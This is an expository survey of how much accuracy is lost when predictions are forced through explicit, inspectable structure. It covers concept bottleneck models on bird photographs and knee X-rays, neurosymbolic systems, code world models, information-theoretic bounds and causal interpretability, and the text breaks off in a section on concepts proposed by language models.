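# The performance cost of requiring predictions to pass through explicit causal structure

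## What it means to route a prediction through explicit structure

To identify a bird's species from a photograph, engineers usually build an end-to-end network, which is a neural network (a large set of numerical weights adjusted on labelled examples) that maps the pixels directly to a species, with no required intermediate form. The alternative is to split the work into two steps. A network first uses the pixels to score a list of named attributes, such as "curved beak" and "red wing". A separate and usually much simpler function then names the species using only those scores. Anyone can print the scores for a photograph, compare them with the bird, and work out which ones led to the answer.

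The list of scores is an example of explicit structure, an intermediate object that people can inspect and through which a program computes its prediction. Logical rules, causal graphs and pieces of computer code can also serve this purpose. Forcing a prediction through such an object restricts the predictor, so one would expect it to reduce accuracy somewhat, and early experience suggested that it did. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, recount how end-to-end networks overtook the attribute-based systems that researchers had built around 2009 to recognise faces and animals. This gave researchers the impression that there was a trade-off between accuracy and legibility.

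### The main forms

The bird classifier is a concept bottleneck model. It first scores a set of human-named concepts, and its designers intend the label to depend only on those scores. Koh and colleagues write the prediction as f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into k concept scores and f turns those scores into an answer. For birds, their f was a single layer of weighted sums. Training requires a label for every concept as well as for the species, and the standard source of both is CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. CUB's attribute labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues set 112 yes-or-no concepts by majority vote within each species. If most of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled black-winged. As a result, some photographs have a label for a body part that isn't visible in them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support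 Systems?* (2026) reports an experiment on people telling two species of sparrow apart and describes having to exclude such photographs.

In a neurosymbolic system, a neural network turns raw input into symbols, and a logical or programmatic procedure computes the answer from them. A common toy problem is adding two handwritten digits. The network gives a probability for each reading of each digit. Arithmetic determines which pairs of digits produce each sum, so the probability that the sum is 3 is the total probability of the pairs (0,3), (1,2), (2,1) and (3,0). De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, argue that the great majority of such systems work this way. The network supplies a degree of belief in every possible assignment of values to the symbols, the logic selects the assignments that satisfy a formula, and the answer is the sum of the beliefs in those assignments.

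Some systems use the logic as a filter instead. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must move forward if the light is green and the road is clear. Suppose a network assigns independent probabilities of 0.9 to a green light, 0.8 to a clear road and 0.7 to moving forward (the numbers are invented). The forbidden combination, a stationary car at a green light on a clear road, then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. The system sets that probability to zero and divides the probabilities of all other combinations by the remaining 0.784, which raises "green, clear, forward" from 0.504 to about 0.64. The rule adjusts the network's answer rather than computing it, so much of the prediction is still left to the network.

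A code world model is a program, usually written by a language model, that predicts how an environment changes after an action. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the rules of a game in ordinary prose and records of a few randomly played games, and had it write Python functions for the legal moves, the next state, the reward and the end of the game. They then generated automatic tests from the recorded moves. A world model's transition accuracy is the share of tested state changes it predicts correctly, which Lehrach and colleagues measure as the share of these tests the program passes. The language model revises the code until transition accuracy reaches 1.0 or the budget runs out, and a conventional search procedure picks moves by running the program forward. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues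 (2026) distinguish this arrangement from one in which a language model predicts the next state itself. In the second arrangement, the network's weights compute the transition, so there is no code to read.

### Readable, complete, causal

Calling all of these systems "interpretable" conflates three properties. A structure is readable if a person can understand it by looking at it. It carries the whole prediction if no information reaches the output by another route. It is causal if its arrows match how the world works, so that changing something in the structure has the same effect as changing it in reality. Most of the structures researchers have tested are readable, fewer carry the whole prediction, and few are causal.

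It is easy to build a readable model whose predictions depend little on its explicit structure. Concept lists are rarely complete, so designers often add a side channel, a route by which information reaches the output without passing through that structure. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe an extreme case, a model whose output is a weighted sum of its concepts and one unnamed neuron. If training stores the answer in that neuron, the weighted sum is still legible but shows only that the answer came from the neuron. They test for this by replacing the side channel's content with something that does not depend on the input and counting how often the prediction stays the same. A score of 60% means that four predictions in ten change. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on digit addition,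 where the concepts contain all the information required for the task.

Even without a side channel, concept scores can carry information about the label beyond what the concepts' names express, which is called leakage. Suppose the score for "curved beak" is 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another. A reader would not take that difference to describe their beaks, but the function that predicts the label from the scores can use it to tell the two species apart. Audits such as *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) try to measure how much accuracy depends on leakage.

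Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, identify a cruder failure in many recent bottlenecks, which compute both concept scores and label scores as weighted sums. If a matrix B turns the network's internal features h into concept scores, and a matrix A turns those into label scores, the output is A(Bh), which equals (AB)h. Given enough concepts, training can reach whatever a single matrix could have reached from the features directly, regardless of what the concepts are named. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters and still got more than 85% accuracy on a 100-class image task. They propose computing the concept scores with a nonlinear step, so that the two matrices can no longer be combined into one.

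A causal model must also predict the effects of interventions. A structural causal model does this with a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and some noise. In an example, again with invented numbers, 20% of people smoke, and 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer. Of people with cancer, 80% cough, compared with 20% of people without it. Overall, 2.8% of people have cancer, but the share is about 10% among those who cough and under 1% among those who do not, so cough helps predict cancer. If everyone took a perfect cough syrup, the causal model would represent this by replacing the equation for cough with the fixed value "no". Cough does not appear in the equation for cancer, so the cancer rate stays at 2.8%. A predictor that treats cough as an input to cancer would wrongly predict a fall to under 1%.

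De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use much the same example against ordinary concept bottlenecks, which in effect draw an arrow from every concept to the label. They compared that flat pattern with the true graph in several simulated domains. In one, a patient-monitoring network with 46 true arrows, the flat pattern had 78 mistaken arrows, while a graph they learned from data with a language model's help had 10. Koh and colleagues had acknowledged this limit from the start, noting that editing a concept in their models changes the prediction but implies nothing about what would happen to a patient. The mechanism is easier to capture in a code world model of a board game, because the game's rules are the whole mechanism and the program either reproduces them or does not.

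### Why people want it

One reason to route a prediction through explicit structure is to let people inspect its basis. A radiologist who gets a grade of "severe arthritis" from a program may want to know whether the grade rests on a bone spur or on a narrow joint space. An alternative is to train an ordinary network and then look for the concepts in its internal activity with a small classifier, called a probe. Koh and colleagues tried this on CUB, where the probes got about 9% of the concept labels wrong and the bottleneck models about 3%. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

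How much people gain from seeing the concepts is less certain. In the sparrow experiment in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, participants were right 73% of the time on their own and 82% of the time when they saw only the model's predicted species. The benefit of displaying concept scores should therefore be measured against the 82% figure, because a comparison with unaided people would overstate it.

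The evidence for correction by hand is stronger. The X-ray model that Koh and colleagues built scores ten clinical signs and then uses them to grade arthritis on a four-level scale. Replacing two of the scores with their true values cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The corrections came from stored annotations, so the experiment simulated a careful radiologist instead of testing with one. A side channel weakens the benefit because uncorrected information may still reach the output through it.

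The same kind of edit answers what-if questions about the model, such as whether it would still have predicted severe arthritis without the bone spur. Doctors more often ask whether a treatment would help the patient, and answering that requires the structure to be causal.

Some researchers also hope that explicit structure will provide safety checks. A neurosymbolic system that gives forbidden outputs a probability of exactly zero cannot produce them, although its network may still misread the traffic light. This protects only against what the rule forbids. The rule for the car forbids standing still at a green light on a clear road but doesn't cover red lights, so it still allows driving through one. A rule can also be too strict. Bortolotti and colleagues note that if it wrongly excludes a valid output, the system can never predict that output, which is one direct way for structure to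 reduce accuracy.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a more ambitious scheme that combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million British research programme, aims to have AI agents model and verify critical systems, and ARIA has funded work on efficiently checkable proof certificates for controllers. Such a proof holds relative to the world model, so if the model leaves out something that matters, the system may still do harm despite having a valid certificate.

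### Measuring the cost

For classifiers, the usual measure is the accuracy gap, which is the end-to-end network's accuracy minus the structured predictor's accuracy on the same task. For language models, researchers compare loss, the average penalty for giving low probability to the text that follows, where a lower loss is better.

Code world models are scored on transition accuracy, which measures prediction, and on results against opponents, which measure play. These scores can diverge. Lehrach and colleagues generate their tests from random games, which seldom reach the positions a strong opponent steers toward, so a program could pass every test and still contain an error that loses games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines this difference. It also reports a case in which both scores were high. In Connect Four, a program with a transition accuracy of 1.0, combined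 with search, beat the same language model choosing moves directly by 29 games to 1. The language model had no search procedure, so the margin reflects both the program and the search.

A developer with a training budget may prefer a figure in units of compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement as the additional training compute that would produce the same improvement without it. The compute-equivalent cost of explicit structure can be defined in a similar way, as the training compute a structured model needs to match an unstructured model's loss, divided by the compute the unstructured model used. If the unstructured model reaches a certain loss with 100 units of compute and the structured one needs 130, the cost is 1.3.

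All of these measures need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can affect the measured gap more than the structure does. For example, a concept bottleneck built on a small network that is several years old might name 80% of birds correctly. The same network, trained end to end on the same photographs, gets 82%, and a large modern network, trained beforehand on hundreds of millions of other images, gets 90%. The bottleneck is 2 points worse than the first baseline and 10 points worse than the second. The structure accounts for the 2 points on the small network. The other 8 come from size and prior training, which a bottleneck could also have had. Someone choosing a product today needs the 10-point figure, but the 2-point figure is the better measure of how much accuracy is lost to the structure itself. That loss might be different on the large network, where it hasn't been measured.

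A matched comparison removes the 8 points because both systems share data, backbone (the main body of the network) and training budget, and differ only in the structure. Tapli and colleagues come close to this by comparing bottlenecks with a plain linear classifier on the same image encoder. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, trained language models with and without a concept layer on the same backbone, data, optimiser and schedule. The match is still imperfect because the concept layer adds parameters. It makes up about 89% of the total at the 10-million-parameter scale and about 4% at 8 billion, so small models with and without the layer differ greatly in size even when they share a backbone.

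It is hard to train a bottleneck and an ordinary classifier on the same data, because the bottleneck also learns from concept labels that the classifier never receives. On CUB, the best bottleneck of Koh and colleagues had an error of 19.9% and the standard network 17.5%, a gap of 2.4 points. They also trained a network that predicts the concepts as a side task, with no bottleneck, and its error was 16.2%. The gap against that network is 3.7 points, which is the fairer comparison because both models learned from the same labels. The extra labels can even put the bottleneck ahead. On a task with coloured digits, De Felice and colleagues report 93.9% accuracy for a plain linear bottleneck and 91.2% for the end-to-end network, but they trained the end-to-end network on the task label alone, so it is hard to say how much of the 2.7-point lead comes from the structure and how much from the labels.

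## What theory says about when the constraint costs accuracy

Experiments like these mix the effect of the structure with the effects of labels and training. Theorists can isolate the structure's effect by working out how well the best possible predictor would do, with unlimited data and computing power, if it received only the concepts instead of the whole input.

### The cost of missing information

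Let X be the input, Y the label and C the concepts, which a program computes from X. A predictor that gives probability p to the correct label has a log loss of −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 1/2 and two bits when p is 1/4. Its average loss is lowest when it reports the true probabilities of Y given X. As *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) notes, this lowest loss is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. A predictor that uses only the concepts has an average loss of at least H(Y|C).

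The cost of the constraint is therefore H(Y|C) − H(Y|X). Because X determines C, H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,C). The difference is then H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C), which is by definition the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|C). The best achievable log loss rises by exactly the information about Y that is in X but not in C. This increase is never negative, and it is zero only when C is sufficient for Y, meaning that the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once the concepts are known. *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (2020) proves that this condition is equivalent to the concepts containing as much information about the label as the input does.

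Suppose the input is two independent fair bits, A and B, and the concept layer keeps only A. If B is 1, the label Y equals A with probability 0.9. If B is 0, Y equals A with probability 0.6 in one version of the example and 0.2 in another.

| Chance that Y equals A when B is 0 | Best accuracy from A and B | Best accuracy from A alone | Best log loss from A and B | Best log loss from A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
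| 0.6 | 75% | 75% | 0.720 bits | 0.811 bits |
| 0.2 | 85% | 55% | 0.595 bits | 0.993 bits |

When the chance is 0.6, A is the best guess whatever B is, so discarding B leaves accuracy at 75%. But the predictor's confidence no longer distinguishes safe guesses from doubtful ones. It is 75% for every input, instead of 90% for half of them and 60% for the rest. When the chance is 0.2, the best guess is either A or its opposite, depending on B. Without B, the best policy is to always guess A, which is right only 55% of the time.

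An accuracy gap of zero therefore doesn't show that the concepts are sufficient, although a small amount of missing information does guarantee a small loss of accuracy. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) gives upper bounds on the same excess for general loss functions. For accuracy, the bound based on ordinary mutual information limits the drop to the square root of half the missing information, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.693 nats). That allows a drop of up to 18 points in the 0.6 version, where the true drop is zero, and up to 37 points in the 0.2 version, where it is 30.

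### Errors in the concepts and in the final rule

The analysis so far assumes that the network predicts the concepts perfectly and that the final step makes the best possible use of them. Real bottlenecks do neither perfectly. The excess log loss of a trained bottleneck is the sum of three terms. The first is the missing information. The second is the change in the best achievable loss when the network's estimated scores replace the correct concept values. The third is the loss added when the final rule uses those scores badly.

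Suppose estimation error makes the network in the 0.6 version misread A at random 10% of the time. Its reading then matches the label with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, so accuracy falls from 75% to 70%, and log loss rises from 0.811 to 0.881 bits. A better image encoder would fix these errors but would not restore the information lost by leaving out B. The estimation term can also be negative. If the score for A varies slightly with B, the final rule can use that variation to recover B, and this leakage lets a bottleneck beat the limit implied by its named concepts.

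The final rule can reduce accuracy even when the concepts are complete. Suppose the layer keeps both bits in the 0.2 version, and the final step is a weighted sum of the concepts, as in the bird classifier of Koh and colleagues. The label tends to match A when B is 1 and differ from it when B is 0. A weighted sum can't represent this reversal, because it gives A the same weight whatever B is. Training it to minimise log loss sets the weight on B to zero, and the model gets 55% accuracy and a loss of 0.993 bits, as if the layer had discarded B. A lookup table with four rows would get 85% and be just as easy to read. A developer who saw only the 30-point gap might waste effort adding concepts.

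### When structure saves data

When training examples are limited, a structured predictor and an end-to-end network both fall short of the best possible predictor, but the structured predictor may come closer.

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) leaves interpretability undefined and treats the demand for it as a constraint that limits the learner to a subset of the available predictors. The error of the chosen predictor has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best predictor in the permitted set, and shrinking the set can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Estimation error is the extra error that results when limited data lead the learner to choose a worse predictor than the best one. A smaller set often reduces estimation error, since fewer bad predictors can fit the training examples by luck. The constraint improves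 accuracy if it reduces estimation error by more than it raises approximation error.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) restates a classical guarantee that if at least one of N candidate rules is perfect, 2(ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to bring the error below ε with probability 1 − δ. For a label that depends on ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^1024 possible rules, and about 14,300 examples are enough for an error of 10% with 95% confidence. If a designer restricts the rules to three particular inputs, 256 rules remain and about 170 examples are enough. These figures are upper limits, and a good learner might need far fewer examples. But if a fourth input also matters, the constrained learner may be left with an error that more data cannot remove.

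The advantage therefore appears mainly in small samples. Once the data far exceed what the larger set of predictors requires, both learners have little estimation error, and only the difference in approximation error remains. Dziugaite and colleagues add that the advantage can disappear sooner if the larger set contains a nearly perfect predictor and the constrained set does not. With m examples, the larger set's estimation error may then shrink as 1/m, while the constrained set's shrinks as 1/√m. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) applies the same reasoning to concept bottlenecks and finds that a tighter constraint improves the guarantee whenever it reduces the complexity term by more than it worsens the fit. These results fit the condition in *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) that accuracy and interpretability conflict only when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

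Stronger results exist for tasks with many steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies a rule that is applied T times, each time adding one symbol to a sequence. The learner has to predict the last symbol. If the training examples show every intermediate symbol, the number of examples the learner needs does not grow with T. This holds for any class of rules with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labelings a class can produce. If the examples show only the last symbol, the number needed depends on the class of rules and can grow at almost any rate from constant to proportional to T. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) gives a lower bound for the worst of these classes, where doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

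The benefit of seeing the steps is also limited. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that a learner without the steps needs at most about 40M/ε times as many examples as one that sees them, where M is the number of steps and ε is the permitted error (the learner with the steps must meet a stricter error target, ε/24). This bound rules out an exponential advantage but allows a very large one, up to a factor of about 4,000 for ten steps and an error of 10%.

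Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, show why a learner can need fewer examples when the examples include intermediate steps. Suppose a wrong candidate gives the wrong final answer on 1% of inputs. A learner that sees only answers needs 299 examples for a 95% chance of ruling it out. If the candidate makes a mistake in the steps or the answer on half of all inputs, five examples that include the steps are enough. The paper defines the information in the steps as −ln of the share of inputs on which a wrong candidate gets both the steps and the answer right, using the wrong candidate that is hardest to expose. For a finite set of N candidates, it proves that the number of examples needed is at most (ln N + ln(1/δ)) divided by this quantity, where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

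In this theory, the steps never hurt as long as some candidate reproduces them correctly. If none does, they can hurt. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which some candidate gets every final answer right but every candidate gets every chain of steps wrong. A learner that tries to match the steps then has no basis for choosing among the candidates, while one that ignores them learns normally. Wrong or inconsistent concept labels might cause a similar problem.

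These theorems support bottlenecks less than they seem to. They concern what the training examples contain and measure error only on the final answer, so the learner doesn't have to route its predictions through the steps. The network that Koh and colleagues trained to predict concepts as a side task used labels for intermediate steps without a bottleneck, and it made fewer errors than their bottleneck model.

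An older argument, in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016), does depend on dividing the system into parts. The paper, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, considers applications that can tolerate almost no failures. To confirm that an end-to-end system fails less than once in a billion cases, engineers must test it on roughly a billion. Suppose instead that an accident requires three detectors to miss the same car, that each misses one car in a million, and that a miss by some detectors makes a miss by another at most 1.1 times as likely. The probability that all three miss it is then at most 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the paper's formula, about 16 million examples without a miss would establish the one-in-a-million rates with 95% confidence, whereas testing the whole system directly would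 take about 9 × 10¹⁸ examples to establish the combined rate.

Almost all of that advantage depends on assuming that the failures are nearly independent. An overturned lorry might cause all three detectors to fail at once, and engineers would need a great many examples to measure how often that happens. Multiplying the failure rates also works only for detectors that back each other up. In a bottleneck, where one wrong concept can make the label wrong, errors in different parts tend to add up.

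### Functions with no short program

A long enough program can represent any function on a finite set of inputs, even if it has to store a table of all the answers. But people cannot read a very long program, and most functions have no short one. For example, the table for a yes-or-no function of 20 bits has 1,048,576 answers, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Fewer than 2^1,048,566 programs are shorter than 1,048,566 bits, and each computes at most one function. Fewer than one function in a thousand therefore has a program more than ten bits shorter than its table.

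This proves that functions without short programs exist, but not that recognising birds is one of them. The functions people care about are not random, and many are highly regular. Still, a network with 25 million 16-bit weights holds 400 million bits, whereas a thousand 40-character lines of code hold about 320,000. If a task involves many thousands of small exceptions, such as how plumage varies with age, season and lighting, the network can store them, but the short program must leave most of them out, which lowers its accuracy.

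A short rule may also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "P or Q or R", where P, Q and R are each a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. These rules are easy to read, and the number of examples needed to identify a good one grows only in proportion to the number of variables. But no algorithm can reliably find one in polynomial time unless RP equals NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

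The task becomes feasible if the learner may express its answer differently. Any rule of this kind is equivalent to a long list of conditions of the form "u or v or w", all of which must hold. An algorithm can start with every possible such condition and delete those that a positive example violates. With 100 variables, it starts with (2 × 100)³, or 8 million, conditions, and the remaining list may be accurate but far too long to read. The bound on the number of examples is also much larger, because it grows with the cube of the number of variables.

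This result concerns the worst case. A search can still succeed on a particular problem, especially when it can draw on more than examples. Lehrach and colleagues, for instance, gave their language model the rules of each game in prose, so it did not have to infer them from recorded moves.

### What causal questions cost

*From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) derives a further restriction that applies when the structure must also answer causal questions. Its main example is a model that predicts whether people would call a face attractive, using three features of a photograph: gender, smiling and high cheekbones. In the paper's causal graph, smiling affects the cheekbones, while gender and smiling are correlated but neither causes the other. For a photograph of a smiling man with high cheekbones, the causal question is what the model would have predicted if he had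 not smiled.

Their definition of causal interpretability applies to a class of models, such as all those that base the prediction on the same features. Each model includes a causal account of how the features and images arise and a rule for making the prediction. The class is causally interpretable for a question if any two of its models that agree on all the observational data (features, images and predictions) also give the same answer. If two models fit the data equally well but give different answers, the data provide no reason to prefer either.

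End-to-end networks fail this test for every question. One network might respond to the smile itself, and another to a hidden factor that accompanies smiling in every photograph. The two networks make identical predictions on all the data, but removing the smile would change only the first network's prediction.

A model that uses all three features can fail too. Suppose it predicts "attractive" if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. If the man weren't smiling, the prediction would depend on whether his cheekbones still looked high. In the example, 60% of smiling faces and 30% of unsmiling faces have high cheekbones, and more than one causal account fits those figures. In one account, the factors that raise a person's cheekbones during a smile are unrelated to those that raise them otherwise, so the man's chance of still having high cheekbones is 30%. (Hwang and colleagues print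 20%, but their equations give 30%.) In another, 60% of people have a bone structure that always shows when they smile and shows half the time when they don't. The man must be one of them, so his chance is 50%.

By Theorem 1, a model can be used to answer "what if W had been different?" if and only if every feature it uses either belongs to W or is a non-descendant of W, which means that W does not affect it directly or through other features. Changing the smile leaves non-descendants unchanged, so the model can read them from the original photograph. It can't read the changed cheekbones there, because the photograph shows them only as they look with the smile. If the model uses only smiling and gender, the user sets smiling to "no", and the model reads gender from the image and applies its rule to both. If gender is uncertain, the model averages the rule's output over the possibilities.

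The theorem also rules out any model that combines the features with the raw image. The image is a descendant of every feature, so using the pixels directly makes every question of this kind unanswerable.

A designer can use Theorem 2 to choose which features to keep. Any list of questions has a single largest permitted set of features, which the designer finds by working out which features are permitted for each question and keeping those permitted for all of them. For the question about smiling, the set is smiling and gender. The designer needs to know what smiling affects but not the rest of the causal graph, which is useful because a complete graph is often hard to obtain.

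By Theorem 4, adding questions to the list can shrink the largest permitted set of features but never enlarge it, and adding features to a model has the same effect on the set of questions it can answer. With three features, there are seven combinations that a user might ask to change. By Theorem 1, the model that uses all three features can answer five of the seven. It fails when the user changes smiling alone, or smiling and gender together. Removing cheekbones from the model makes all seven answerable.

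The full model can still answer a question that changes smiling and cheekbones together, because the user then specifies what happens to the cheekbones. This limits how much the theorem counts against ordinary concept bottlenecks, since a user can edit all the scores by hand and see how the final rule's output changes. But the model can't predict how the cheekbones would have changed if the user had edited only smiling.

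Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on BarMNIST, a set of 60,000 images generated from known equations. Each image shows a coloured handwritten digit, sometimes with a bar across the top. The features are whether the digit is 5 or more, its colour (one of two), and whether the bar is present. The digit affects the bar and is correlated with the colour, and the label depends on all three features plus random noise. They trained models on different sets of features and compared each model's estimates with the true answers.

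The model with all three features was the most accurate, but its estimates of what would happen if the digit changed were badly wrong. The model with digit and colour and the model with the digit alone both estimated this correctly. Every model correctly estimated the effect of changing the colour, which affects neither of the other features. The equations imply that the highest possible accuracy is 90% with all three features, 85.2% with digit and colour, and 69.2% with the digit alone. Estimating the effect of changing the digit correctly therefore lowers the maximum accuracy by at least 4.8 points here. Using the digit alone lowers it by another 16 points without improving those estimates, which is why it matters to use the largest permitted set of features.

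Those figures depend on the probabilities that Hwang and colleagues chose when they built the data. If the bar had matched the digit in every image, a model could have ignored the bar without losing accuracy. Theorem 4 compares sets of features but does not quantify the accuracy lost. Dropping a feature increases log loss by the information that feature has about the label beyond the remaining features, and this amount differs from task to task. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that features that cause the label remain predictive under interventions that break other correlations, so the loss in accuracy may also differ after conditions change.

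Hwang and colleagues also tried the smiling question on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. Their model that used only smiling and gender consistently predicted that a smile would make a face more attractive, while models that also used cheekbones often predicted no improvement. Nobody can observe how the same photograph would have looked with a smile, so the experiment could only compare the models' predictions, not measure how much accuracy the restricted model lost.

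## Concept bottlenecks compared with the same network unconstrained

Researchers can measure how much explicit structure reduces accuracy most directly in image classifiers, because they can train the same network with and without a concept layer and test both on the same photographs. Many of these studies use the CUB bird photographs, a hard test because some species differ only in small details of plumage or beak. All CUB photographs of a species share the same 112 concept labels, so a full set of correct labels would identify any species whose combination is unique. A bottleneck's accuracy on CUB therefore depends heavily on how well its network predicts the concepts from a photograph.

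### Training a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues trained bottlenecks in three ways. In independent training, the image network learns to predict the concepts, and the final step learns separately to predict the label from the true concept values. The final step is therefore not exposed to the network's errors until testing. In sequential training, the final step learns from the concept scores produced by the trained network, so it can give less weight to concepts that the network often gets wrong. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A large λ keeps the scores close to the named concepts, while a small λ allows them to deviate when that helps to predict the label. Setting λ to zero gives an ordinary network.

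| Model | Error on CUB | Error on knee X-rays (grades) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Network with concepts as a side task | 16.2% | 0.425 |

On CUB, the joint model trails the standard network by 2.4 points and the sequential model by 6.8. Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the joint model, which let the label strongly influence the concept scores. The joint model's average concept error was slightly lower than the sequential model's, at 3.1% against 3.4%, so joint training may have improved its predictions of the concepts that matter. Leakage may also have helped, and later audits found that much of the accuracy on CUB comes from information that bypasses the concepts.

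On the knee X-rays, the bottlenecks did better than the standard network. Radiologists use the ten clinical signs directly to assign the arthritis grade, so the concepts contain most of what defines the label. The signs also vary between patients with the same grade, so their labels give the network information about each image that the grade alone does not. The joint bottleneck did slightly better than the side-task network, which learned from the same labels, but the difference (0.418 against 0.425) is within the variation between training runs. The X-ray bottlenecks also matched the standard network's accuracy with far fewer training images, which is consistent with structure helping most when data are scarce.

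### Giving each concept more room

An ordinary bottleneck passes on one number per concept, which leaves out most of what the network has detected about a beak or a wing. In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the concept embedding model (CEM) to relax this limit. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent. It mixes them in proportion to the concept's predicted probability, and the final step takes the mixed vectors as input. If each vector has 16 numbers, the final step for CUB receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

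A concept bottleneck can perform as well as an unconstrained network. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on CUB. The end-to-end network reached 81.7%, a concept embedding model (CEM) reached 81.8%, and a plain bottleneck with a weighted sum as its final step reached 68.6%.

The embeddings recover the accuracy by encoding information beyond the concept. The vector for "curved beak" can also describe the bird's feet, and De Santis and colleagues attribute CEM's accuracy to this extra information from the image. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measured this leakage in six kinds of bottleneck. On one of its two measures, a later version of CEM scored nearly twice as high as any of the others. CEM's accuracy still depends somewhat on the concept list. When De Santis and colleagues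 removed some of the CUB concepts, it fell to 77.7%, compared with 81.3% for the end-to-end network.

### Why readable final rules lose more

A person can read CEM's concept probabilities but not the rule that turns its vectors into a species. Other designs keep the final rule readable, and most of them lose much more accuracy. LICEM takes a weighted sum of the concept scores, using weights that a network computes for each image. DCR builds a logical rule for each image, and CMR selects from a fixed set of logical rules. De Santis and colleagues tested all three on both the full and shortened concept lists.

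| Final step | Full list | Shortened list |
|---|---|---|
| None (end-to-end network) | 81.7% | 81.3% |
| Opaque network reading concept vectors (CEM) | 81.8% | 77.7% |
| Opaque network reading concept scores | 70.4% | 56.1% |
| Weighted sum, weights chosen per image (LICEM) | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| Weighted sum, fixed weights | 68.6% | 54.6% |
| Logical rule built per image (DCR) | 19.8% | 61.5% |
| Single fixed set of logical rules (CMR) | 0.5% | 53.5% |

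With the full list, replacing the weighted sum with an opaque network that takes the same kind of concept scores gains only 1.8 points. The other 11.3 points of the plain bottleneck's gap therefore seem to come from reducing each concept to a single score. CEM avoids that loss by passing on more than one number per concept, so its advantage is little evidence of how much accuracy a readable weighted sum loses.

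Logical rules have a different problem, because a rule such as "curved beak and red wing and white belly" fails if the network gets any one of its conditions wrong. In a weighted sum, a wrong concept only shifts the total, and the other concepts can outweigh it. If the network gets each concept wrong 3.4% of the time, as in the sequential bottleneck of Koh and colleagues, and the mistakes are independent, it has about a 50% chance of getting 20 concepts right and about a 2% chance of getting all 112 right. These figures are rough because real mistakes tend to occur together, but they fit the jump in DCR's accuracy from 19.8% to 61.5% when the list of concepts became shorter.

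De Santis and colleagues also propose a compromise in which the model has several readable rules and a network picks one for each image. With the shortened list, adding a second weighted sum raised accuracy on CUB from 54.6% to 68.4%. On a set of 50 animal species with some concepts removed, it raised accuracy from 74.2% to 97.3%, close to the end-to-end network's 97.6%. But the network that picks the rule is opaque and takes the whole image as input. Its choice of rule is a small side channel, because it can distinguish two animals that share the same remaining concepts.

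A concept bottleneck can perform much worse than an end-to-end network even when its final rule is correct. In one test, models predicted a pendulum's horizontal position from an image. An automatic search over formulas found the true one, 8 × sin(angle) + 10, but the bottleneck model's average error was 0.46, against 0.14 for the end-to-end network. Replacing the formula with an opaque final step also gave an error of 0.46. When the researchers supplied the correct angle, the formula's error fell to zero, which shows that the error came from estimating the angle.

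### Concepts proposed by language models

Human annotation limits both the number of concepts and the tasks that can use them. Researchers avoid it by asking a language model which visual features distinguish each class. A vision-language model such as CLIP, trained to match images with captions, then scores how closely an image fits each phrase, and a weighted sum of the scores gives the label. This makes it easy to create hundreds of concepts for a specific task.

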